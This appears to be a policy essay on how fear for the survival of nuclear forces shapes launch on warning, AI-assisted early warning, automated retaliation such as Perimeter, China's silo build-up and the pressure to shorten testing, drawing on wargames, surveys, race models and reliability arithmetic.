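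Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a computer attack that would probably stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons. They told other teams that the rival had such an exploit against them. The remaining teams faced both conditions or neither. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability used almost identical language, including the same warnings about uncertainty.

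No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder crisis. In the second, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike.

| What the team had | Nuclear use in the severe crisis |
|---|---|
| An exploit but no vulnerability | 21% |
| An exploit and a vulnerability | 11% |
| A vulnerability but no exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 0% |

The result fits the simple model. A team with an exploit could expect less retaliation, so the exploit lowered *F*. A vulnerability alone gave a team more to fear but no better way to disarm its rival. Many vulnerable players said the vulnerability made them more restrained, partly because they doubted their own weapons would work.

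Players also had great faith in their exploits. In the severe crisis, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those with both. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign, 39 included a computer attack on the rival's command system, and 19 of those combined it with attacks by other forces. Schneider and colleagues connect this to Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay's argument that an attacker may rush to use such an advantage because it could soon disappear.

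Fear led many teams with a vulnerability to give lower commanders authority to launch, or to plan to automate the launch, in order to maintain the threat of retaliation. One team told those commanders to retaliate after an attack on its command system, even if the enemy had used no nuclear weapons. This is direct evidence that people who doubt they could retaliate may give up some human control over retaliation, although the players did not have to build or test the systems they chose.

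The figures on nuclear use should be read with caution. Teams used nuclear weapons in only 9 per cent of the severe-crisis games, about ten teams at most, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent rests on very few decisions. The teams had no live opponent, and the researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The exploit also disabled weapons without finding them. A closer test of the effect of sensing would give every team the same submarines and launchers and change only what intelligence advisers said about the rival's ability to track them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) still describes the wider debate about computer attacks and nuclear war as full of contradictory assumptions.

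A laboratory game gives cleaner evidence of how people act when they can see an opponent's weakness. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired 228 students at an Australian university for 13 rounds. Players earned a few dollars a round and could spend one dollar on a "token", which the paper treats as a rocket. For $1.50, a player could "deactivate" the other. If the attacker had more tokens, the victim lost all past earnings and nine-tenths of future ones. If they had equal numbers, both suffered. An attacker with fewer tokens harmed only themselves. Attacking brought no profit, so a player interested only in money had no reason to do it.

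When players could see each other's tokens, one player attacked in 13 of 29 pairs. Nine players in this version attacked as soon as they had a one-token lead. When the tokens were hidden, a player attacked in three of 29 pairs, and one of those attackers later said it had been a mistake. In 16 of the hidden pairs, one player held more tokens but neither player knew it, and all 16 pairs stayed at peace.

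This supports Geist's view that uncertainty restrains attackers. Visibility was dangerous when it revealed an advantage, but in 12 of the visible pairs both players kept buying tokens at the same rate and neither attacked. In another version, one player started half a token ahead and everyone could see it, and attacks occurred in 21 of 30 pairs. When such unequal pairs could bargain over extra money each round, attacks fell to seven of 26 pairs. The comparisons between versions are more useful than the percentages, because students playing for small sums are a weak guide to how presidents would act, and the neutral wording removed most of the horror of nuclear war.

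The survey evidence covers public opinion in the country considering an attack. *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (Haworth, Sagan and Valentino, 2019) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,000 Americans. Respondents read an invented news article in which North Korea had developed a missile that could carry a nuclear weapon to anywhere in the United States, and the president was considering an attack. The article varied between groups in whether the strike was nuclear or conventional, its chance of success, and the number of deaths.

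According to 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019), most survey respondents preferred not to attack, and the share who preferred an attack fell to 23 per cent when its chance of success was only 50 per cent. UPI (2019) reported that 33 per cent chose a nuclear attack even though it would kill hundreds of thousands of North Koreans. 38 North objected that headlines about the survey did not distinguish between wanting a strike and approving of one the president had already ordered.

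The invented article also included a warning from American military leaders that an attack would probably be less effective later. It said little about diplomacy or about why North Korea might choose not to attack. One supporter of a strike compared a 10 per cent chance of retaliation if the United States attacked with a 100 per cent chance of a future North Korean attack if it waited. This assumption sets *p* to 1, which makes almost any first strike that reduces the damage look worthwhile. 38 North replied that North Korea's government would almost certainly not survive a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies, which gives it a strong reason not to launch one.

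## What states do when they doubt their forces can hide

In the wargame on nuclear command systems, teams that doubted they could retaliate often delegated the power to launch or planned to automate it. Real governments have more time and money than those players did, and many of their options don't require AI.

### Seven ways to respond

Governments publish few comparable costs, so the table below gives only rough judgements.

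| Response | Cost | Time needed | Effect in a crisis | Autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and silos | High | Years | More weapons survive, but a rival may see preparation for an attack | None |
| More submarines at sea and launchers on the road | Low for existing ones, high for new ones | Days or years | Safer once dispersed, but the departure can alarm a rival | None |
| Better decoys, tunnels and defences | Low to moderate | Months or years | Mostly calming, because they threaten nobody | None |
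| Launch on warning | High, for satellites and radars | Years | Attacking silos gains less, but a false alarm could start a war | Automated detection, with people deciding |
| Delegated launch authority | Very low | Days | Retaliation survives the loss of leaders, but more people could launch by mistake | None |
| Automatic retaliation | Moderate | Years | Retaliation survives the loss of leaders, but a fault could launch missiles | High |
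| New delivery systems | High | A decade or more | Surviving weapons are more likely to get past defences | Varies by weapon |

With a larger arsenal, more warheads survive an attack. If 5 per cent of China's 620 warheads survived, 31 would be left, and if it had 1,000, 50 would be left. But raising the surviving share of the present arsenal from 5 to 8 per cent would also leave about 50. Better hiding can therefore replace a larger arsenal, often at a lower cost. Fetter and Sankaran describe Soviet work in the 1980s on an intercontinental missile and launcher that would fit inside a vehicle that looked identical to a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, an analyst could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads. A worried government may still prefer more warheads, because it can count them but cannot test a disguise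 against a rival's secret sensors.

Delegation and automatic retaliation address a different fear, decapitation, the loss of a country's leaders or their communications before they can order a response. A state can also reduce this danger by making its communications harder to destroy. Fetter and Sankaran note that with 30,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth. An attacker could not disable such a network by shooting down a few satellites, and leaders would still decide for themselves whether to retaliate.

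New delivery systems mostly help warheads get past missile defences. A hypersonic glide vehicle rides into space on a ballistic missile, soon re-enters the atmosphere and glides to its target at an altitude of 40 to 50 kilometres. The American interceptors that protect large areas cannot hit anything below 100 kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran think this is probably the main reason Russia and China are building long-range nuclear glide vehicles. They expect these weapons to strengthen deterrence, since a state that is confident its surviving warheads will get through has less need to build more.

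### Launch on warning, step by step

Launch on warning protects missiles that an enemy has already found, by firing them before they can be hit. *Missile Defense Reimagined* (Deaile, 2026) describes how the American warning system works, and the last step below adds the launch.

1. Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles.
2. Ground radars, including those in Greenland and Alaska, detect the warheads and refine the estimate of where they are going.
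3. A command centre combines the satellite and radar data with other intelligence.
4. Military and civilian leaders confer, and the president decides.
5. Crews receive the order and launch their missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive.

Under current American doctrine, the president can launch silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology, because the two kinds of sensor rely on different physics. Sunlight reflected from clouds might fool an infrared satellite, as it did a Soviet one in 1983, but it would not produce a radar echo. If satellites wrongly reported a large attack once every five years, and radars wrongly confirmed one in a thousand of those reports, a confirmed false alarm would occur about once every 5,000 years.

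Waiting for radar to detect an attack takes longer if the attacker uses a glide vehicle, which flies low and stays below the radar's horizon until late in its flight. Fetter and Sankaran calculate the effect for an attack from the Russian missile base at Dombarovsky on the American silos at Minot, North Dakota. This route is the most favourable case for radar detection because it passes almost directly over the American radar at Thule in Greenland. They compare the glide vehicle with a ballistic warhead that follows the path needing the least energy. They assume that the president must give the order to launch at least nine minutes before the first warhead lands for all the missiles to escape.

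The table combines their result with the flight times they give for 8,500 kilometres, roughly the length of the route.

| Minutes after launch | Ballistic warhead | Glide vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the attack | 8 | 17 |
| Last moment for the president's order | 22 | 19 |
| Weapon arrives | 31 | 28 |
| **Time to decide after confirmation** | **14** | **2** |

Later radar detection accounts for nine of the 12 minutes of lost warning, and the glide vehicle's shorter flight accounts for the other three. A ballistic warhead on a lower, faster path would arrive two to four minutes before the glide vehicle.

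If satellites reported the launch after two minutes, the president would have 17 minutes before the deadline, but radar confirmation would come only two minutes before it. The United States could shorten the wait for confirmation by accepting two separate infrared detections instead, one of the missile's exhaust and one of the hot glide vehicle. Both would come from satellites, however, so a fault common to infrared sensors could affect both.

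Russia or China would need hundreds of intercontinental glide vehicles to threaten most of the 400 American silos. Even then, a president who did not launch the silo missiles before they were hit would still have submarines at sea. Doubt about whether those submarines can hide would remove much of that reassurance, which is a good reason to wait. Fear of better sonar could therefore increase the pressure to launch the missiles on land.

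### AI in warning and command

Two minutes gives people little time to check that the sensors are working, compare the warning with other intelligence, estimate what the attack would destroy and explain the options to a leader who may have been asleep. Software can do much of this work while the missiles are still rising, so a shorter deadline makes automated warning and advice more attractive, even to a government that would never automate the launch itself.

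Nuclear command systems have used automation for decades. Computers following fixed rules identify missile launches and estimate trajectories, then pass the results to human operators. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe Pathfinder, a newer system at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Pathfinder combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Operators previously had to view this data in separate systems.

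US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". It also promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The main American review of nuclear policy in 2018 had not mentioned AI directly.

Some Chinese researchers expect much greater acceleration. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This forecast comes from a rival's analysts and does not establish that the United States has such a plan. Faster analysis could also make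 a crisis safer, because a president who had 14 minutes to decide and received good advice in 90 seconds would have more than 12 minutes left to question it.

It is less certain whether leaders would question it. Philip Reiner said that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything that tells leaders whether to launch, according to *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026). An incident in the spring of 2026 supports his concern. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). CNN first reported the incident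 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The intelligence report did not concern an incoming missile, but it led to military preparations even though people had handled it first.

The same warning is also more convincing when leaders already think an attack is likely. Suppose a set of sensor readings is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as without one. If leaders had put the chance of an attack at one in a million, the readings raise it to about 1 per cent. If they had put it at one in 100 during a severe crisis, the same readings raise it to 99 per cent. A better classifier makes the readings more informative, but the initial estimate is a political judgement, and a government that believes its forces are exposed will tend to set it higher.

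### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating retaliation. Its Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", was meant to ensure that surviving missiles would fire even if an attack killed the leadership. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* explains that the system normally stayed semi-dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis.

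In the usual account, Perimeter then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using sensors that measured light, radiation, pressure and ground shock. If it found them, it checked whether communication with the General Staff still worked. The power to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker only if that link was dead. The crew could then send up command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders in flight to the remaining missiles. On this account, the system transferred authority and delivered the order automatically, but the crew still decided whether to launch.

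WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, a blog post, quotes interviews with two Soviet insiders, Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who said Perimeter's purpose was restraint. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists". The argument makes sense because certain retaliation removes the need to launch before the evidence is clear. But both men were speaking long afterwards and had reason to present the system in a good light. Their argument also holds only if the system can distinguish a war from an accident combined with a broken cable.

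The clearest motive for Perimeter was fear of decapitation. American Pershing II missiles, which arrived in West Germany in late 1983, were very accurate and could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in roughly ten minutes. The National Interest emphasises another fear, that the United States might strike first and then shoot down the Soviet missiles that survived. Both fears could have made Perimeter seem more urgent, but Soviet engineers had begun work on it in the 1970s, before Pershing II arrived and before President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983. Perimeter protected the order to retaliate, but it would not have helped missile submarines or mobile launchers to hide, and retaliation still depended on some weapons surviving.

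### Poseidon and missile defence

Russia's Poseidon is a very large torpedo, powered by a small nuclear reactor and designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. Russian television showed a diagram of it in November 2015, in footage of a meeting where President Vladimir Putin criticised American missile defence. In March 2018 he officially presented Poseidon and several other weapons as a response to the American withdrawal in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. In October 2025 he announced that Russia had tested Poseidon with its reactor running.

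The weapon's design fits Putin's explanation, because interceptors built to hit warheads in space cannot stop a weapon that stays underwater. Lair and colleagues warn that putting interceptors in orbit would encourage destabilizing responses from rivals. But leaders also have prestige and bargaining reasons to blame an enemy for an expensive weapon, so Putin's statement alone does not prove why Russia built it.

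Fear of being found explains Poseidon less well, because the submarine that carries it to sea can be hunted like any other. Speed cannot have been the attraction either. At 100 kilometres an hour, the torpedo would need about four days to cross 10,000 kilometres, so it would be useful mainly for retaliation.

Poseidon needs a good deal of autonomy because radio waves do not travel far through seawater. Once launched, it would have to navigate, avoid obstacles and manage its reactor for days with little or no human contact. Public evidence does not show how reliably it can do this, and one announced test is not enough to judge whether it could cross an ocean while an enemy tried to stop it.

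### China's new silos

China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has since more than doubled that number. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China is sizing its force against its main adversary, as it has in the past. In the 1980s that adversary was the Soviet Union, and China stopped expanding its force and producing nuclear material for weapons once it could strike back at Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Zhang concludes that their strongest concern was whether enough weapons would survive American counterforce strikes and missile defences.

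American policy gave China grounds for concern. Zhao (2026) writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that American debates about disarming an enemy, and official interest in damage limitation, convinced Beijing that Washington was preparing to fight a nuclear war. American officials reject that description and see China's largely unexplained build-up as the greater danger. Some suspect that China wants to match the American arsenal or coerce its neighbours. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found international experts divided over whether the build-up is defensive or has more ambitious aims.

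According to Stanciuc, Chinese military researchers now also fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. But by Zhang's dating, China decided on the build-up years before the researchers' studies, so AI may be prolonging it without having started it. Noude adds that the New York Times investigation contains no official statement from Beijing and does not show that AI can already locate the missiles. The fear could still make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal.

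China's three silo fields do little to address a fear of being found. Independent researchers revealed them publicly in 2021, and anyone with commercial satellite images can count the roughly 320 silos. Instead, the silos increase the number of warheads an attack would require. An attacker who does not know which silos are loaded has to target them all, and aiming two warheads at each would use 640, more than a third of the approximately 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

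Having many silos would not by itself save many missiles, however. At the 90 per cent success rate that Lieber and Press estimate, only about three silos would survive, perhaps one of them with a missile inside. China could retaliate with far more of its silo-based missiles if it launched them before the incoming warheads landed, which helps explain why it is also improving its early warning.

The defensive explanation fits most of this, but not all. The Pentagon believes that China is seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which a force meant only to retaliate against cities would not need. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) finds that China has become more interested in smaller weapons and launch on warning, but has kept its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. On balance, fear that its forces would not survive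 an attack is the best-supported motive for the expansion as a whole. That fear comes mainly from American missile defence and precision weapons, and more recently also from AI.

### China's early-warning posture

In a November 2025 white paper, China's government accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defence and strategic offence, and listed improvements to China's early warning, rapid response and survivability, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. The white paper does not confirm the Pentagon's claim that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. In 2019, Putin named support for China's warning system as an area of Russian cooperation, according to the Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026).

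According to the American assessment described in Korda (2026), *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars can then probably confirm the attack. If an American submarine's missile took 20 minutes to arrive, the alert took four minutes, and Chinese crews needed the nine minutes assumed for American crews, about seven minutes would remain to confirm the attack and decide how to respond.

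Korda infers that China is developing a system similar to the American one, in which satellites and radars must each detect an attack independently before a launch. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China probably lacks that safeguard, though Korda agrees with them that it has the satellites and radars.

Richter and Tom point to Chinese research that uses machine learning to merge data from several sensors into one judgement. Suppose the satellite data indicate an attack with odds of 10,000 to 1, while the radar data indicate no attack with odds of 10 to 1. If the errors are independent, the merged odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of an attack, and the system sounds the alarm. If the rules required both sensors to confirm an attack, the process would stop because the radar had not confirmed it. Merging makes better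 use of the data when the estimates are right, but a greatly overstated estimate from one sensor can outweigh data from another that is working properly.

Chinese military writers also seem to value speed over caution. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical works on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing an attack, an emphasis American analysts did not share. They add that a Rocket Force research official more recently won praise for removing security measures that slowed command. But several Chinese analysts hope that AI will separate real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time. This evidence comes from publications, not operating orders, and Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders cannot be confident about the rules. They consider automatic retaliation unlikely, and in 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden both affirmed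 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The new equipment may not be fully reliable either. The Pentagon reported that corruption had contributed to faults such as malfunctioning silo lids. Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm the Pentagon's count of loaded silos.

China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles, which for now limits what a false alarm could set off. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) assign 601 warheads to China's operational forces but estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026. A launch-on-warning force needs its warheads already mounted, so each silo that China arms for a faster response removes some of that protection.

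## Why fear of falling behind could shorten testing

A government that fears for its nuclear force and chooses an automated system has to decide how long to test the system before relying on it. Fear affects that decision mainly by giving the government a deadline.

Suppose a government expects its rival to be able to track its submarines from 2030. It can deploy an automated warning system in 2030 with little testing, or in 2033 after thorough testing. It believes that exposed submarines would add 1 percentage point to the annual chance of an enemy strike. It expects the untested system to remove 0.7 points of that risk but to add a 0.2-point annual chance that a fault starts a war by mistake. Each year of delay for testing would therefore leave the country with 0.5 points more risk, so the government deploys the system in 2030. If it expected the rival to gain this ability in 2034, it could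 finish testing before its submarines were exposed.

The calculation goes wrong if the government overestimates the danger of exposure. If exposure actually adds only 0.1 of a point, the untested system removes 0.07 of that but adds 0.2, so waiting would have been safer. The government can make this mistake even if it judges its own software perfectly.

### Trading safety for a lead

Researchers have studied similar choices with mathematical models of a race in which each side can go faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and suggests that it also applies to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

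Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's project succeeds. The number *e*, called enmity, ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

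When two teams know each other's capability, the leader bases its level of safety on when the laggard would try to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To draw level, the laggard has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ, which is also its expected score if it then wins. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most safety the leader can choose without losing its lead. At maximum enmity (*e* = 1), a leader ahead by 0.5 accepts a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and one ahead by only 0.1 accepts 90 per cent.

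The table below applies the model's formulas to four cases. A higher μ means skill matters more to the result and cutting corners matters less.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Disaster risk if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

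Greater enmity never lowers the risk, and extra teams usually raise it. The risk is lowest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether a gamble would help. Which of the other two columns is riskier varies, because the danger has a different source in each. A team that knows only its own capability gambles when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, even strong teams gamble if they are closely matched.

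### When a close race is safer

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have performance levels *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub>, again capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*<sub>1</sub> − *k*<sub>2</sub>)))

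where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when it is 10, and more than 99 per cent when it is 50. In a less decisive race, cutting corners gains little, so states take more care. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below.

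Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The case is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but it is weaker evidence about testing because the paper does not show that the Air Force skipped any trials.

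*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states each gain technical knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state can wait, field the most powerful system it can build, or field a weaker one it understands better. A state scores 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both score −1 if there is a disaster.

A simplified version of the laggard's decision shows why a close race can be safer. Suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it fields its crude system now, there is a chance *q* that this ends the race, either by winning it or by causing a disaster, and the chance of disaster alone is δ. Fielding looks better when

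*eq* > δ

With *e* at 0.6 and δ at 0.11, a laggard whose system has a 40 per cent chance of ending the race will field it, because 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is more than 0.11. If the chance is only 15 per cent, the laggard waits. A capable laggard that catches up may be able to field an equally powerful version that it understands better, perhaps with a 1 per cent risk of disaster, so the danger falls as the gap closes. If the laggard is weak or enmity is only moderate, the laggard stays out while it is behind, and the danger rises when it joins the race.

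Partial safety improvements also call for caution, because in the model they can lead states to field a system that is still dangerous. In one example with low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful version if each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster, but both field it at every stage if the risk is below about 17 per cent. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. This result assumes that the two states settle on the safest course open to them, which real rivals may not manage.

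Rivals might also agree not to race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leadership are high, whether such a pact can hold depends on how far behind the laggard is.

### Whether a nuclear force is a prize

Unlike these races, a race to protect nuclear forces has no finishing line. The United States and Russia can both have forces that would survive an attack, and each is probably safer in a crisis if the other is confident that its own forces would survive. A rival's success in hiding its submarines is therefore a small loss, or even a gain. In the models, this corresponds to low enmity, which gives states little reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly expect states to take few risks to develop a slightly better fighter jet or tank,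 even against a bitter rival, because coming second does them little harm.

The ability to disarm a rival is more like a prize, and Pimpale's forecast of a country with a large AI lead fits the models best. But given the obstacles to a disarming strike, a small lead in one technology would probably not decide the contest. Governments may still rush, dangerously, because they act on how decisive they think the race is. A leader convinced that a breakthrough in sonar will soon expose every submarine has the same reason to hurry whether or not the breakthrough comes.

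In another respect, the models may understate the risk. In the basic versions of Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, and it has only one chance to do so. But rival warning systems operate side by side for years, and either could start a war. If each had a 1 per cent chance of doing so every year, the chance of war over 20 years would be 33 per cent. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined races in which the loser's choices affect the risk. In those races, both sides took less care, because each bore the full burden of its own caution but received only part of the benefit.

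The models therefore explain how a government could decide to field a system too early, but they do not measure the pressure to do so. The strength of that pressure depends on how much a real government thinks it would lose by waiting.

### Speed and insecure arsenals

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, has given two reasons why some governments might think they would lose a great deal by falling behind. The first is speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he explains that armed forces want AI partly to operate at "machine speed" and act before an opponent has decided what to do. If one side's defences choose targets in seconds and the other's officers take minutes, the slower side has to automate or keep acting second. Leaders may also fear losing a conventional war before they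 have time to consider nuclear weapons. That fear could lead them to adopt launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance.

*Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative account of a seminar, reports Horowitz's warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

The pressure to automate is greatest in missile defence and early warning, where people would have the least time to correct a mistake. For interceptors in orbit, saving 30 seconds could remove the need for thousands of satellites. By contrast, a hunt for missile submarines takes weeks, so deciding a minute sooner gains almost nothing.

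Horowitz's second reason is insecurity. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that a state confident in its second-strike capability has little to gain from risky automation, while one that doubts that capability may accept more risk. Such a state might automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles that can stay deployed longer, let missiles select some of their own targets, or move towards automatic launch.

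Their argument builds on what the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the "always-never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always be ready to fire on a valid order and must never fire without one. Measures that help meet the first requirement tend to make the second harder to meet. A state that might lose its whole force has more to fear from a missed warning, so it has more reason to use a sensitive warning system and tolerate its false alarms.

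The evidence for this link is thin. Horowitz calls it an open empirical question, although he names North Korea and Pakistan as states that might be tempted. The wargame in which vulnerable teams delegated or automated their launches supports it, and Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons is consistent with it.

Horowitz offers another explanation for much the same behaviour. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and automation lets a few loyal people control more weapons. If North Korea automated its launches, outsiders could not easily tell whether it feared an American attack or a coup.

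### Why commanders might hold back

Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt his own warning. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work," he writes. Armed forces test new equipment strictly, increasingly understand how algorithms fail, and want full control over weapons that can destroy cities. He therefore considers fully automated early warning less likely in practice than in theory, even for a state that fears decapitation. In 2016, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because he liked "the man in the loop".

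People can also be quick to distrust machines. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which participants preferred a human forecaster even after they had seen an algorithm do better. They also lost confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after a mistake.

This distrust may not last. Horowitz describes a common cycle in which users first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and eventually learn what it can do. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm is strong enough to get a system into service while serious faults remain. Human supervision is a poor substitute for testing because the supervisor may not catch those faults. In one set of flight-simulator experiments, people with a very good but imperfect automated aid missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when their training and fully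 reliable instruments contradicted it.

Commanders have a further reason for caution, because an unreliable force is a poor deterrent. A threat to retaliate works by making an enemy expect a worse outcome if it attacks than if it doesn't. Suppose an automated force would retaliate after 90 per cent of attacks, but had a 20 per cent chance of firing by mistake in a severe crisis. Holding back would lower the enemy's chance of being hit by 70 percentage points. A force that retaliated after only 80 per cent of attacks but never fired by mistake would give the enemy a stronger reason to hold back, because doing so would lower that chance by 80 points. The risk of a mistaken launch also gives the enemy a motive to strike first, because it could be hit even if it waits.

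A government might nevertheless want its enemy to worry about losing control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help, with the type of threat assigned at random. All three experiments gave some evidence that automated nuclear threats were more credible or more effective than threats under human control, but the results were inconsistent. The public also saw Russia as more dangerous, and was more willing to support military spending, after reading automated threats than after reading vague ones.

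The experiments weaken the claim that no government could gain from dangerous automation. However, they concern a threat made to win a territorial dispute, and respondents knew about the automation because the researchers told them. A real government would struggle to prove what its software would do. Schwartz and Horowitz also do not test whether a retaliatory force that often failed would deter an enemy, so commanders would still have good reason to demand reliability.

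### What trials can prove

Proving reliability takes far more trials than most people would guess. If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. After *n* trials without a failure, the usual 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, the value at which that chance falls to 5 per cent.

The table shows how many trials in a row must succeed to rule out a given failure rate. The last column shows how long this would take one underwater drone making 60-day patrols.

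| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Years for one drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 492 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 4,900 |

One failure during testing would raise the number of trials needed for the third row from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, so bad luck could delay a good system.

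A warning system runs every day, so even rare errors add up. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert each day has a 31 per cent chance of at least one in a year and a 97 per cent chance in ten years. A year of trials without a false alert cannot rule out a 95 per cent chance of at least one in the following year. Three years without one would lower that figure only to 63 per cent. To show that the yearly chance was below 1 per cent, the operators would need about 300 years without a false alert.

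Shortening a test from three years to one makes little practical difference to assurance about very rare faults, because both periods are far too short. Shortening it to a month is much worse, because it lets common faults through. A fault that appears on average once in 100 days has a 97 per cent chance of appearing in a year of trials, but only a 26 per cent chance in a month.

Engineers can get more trials by replaying old recordings or running simulations. A computer might complete 3,000 simulated attacks in a day, but the result would apply only to attacks like those simulated. The trials also have to be independent, because 3,000 small variations on one scenario may reveal little more than a few dozen different scenarios would.

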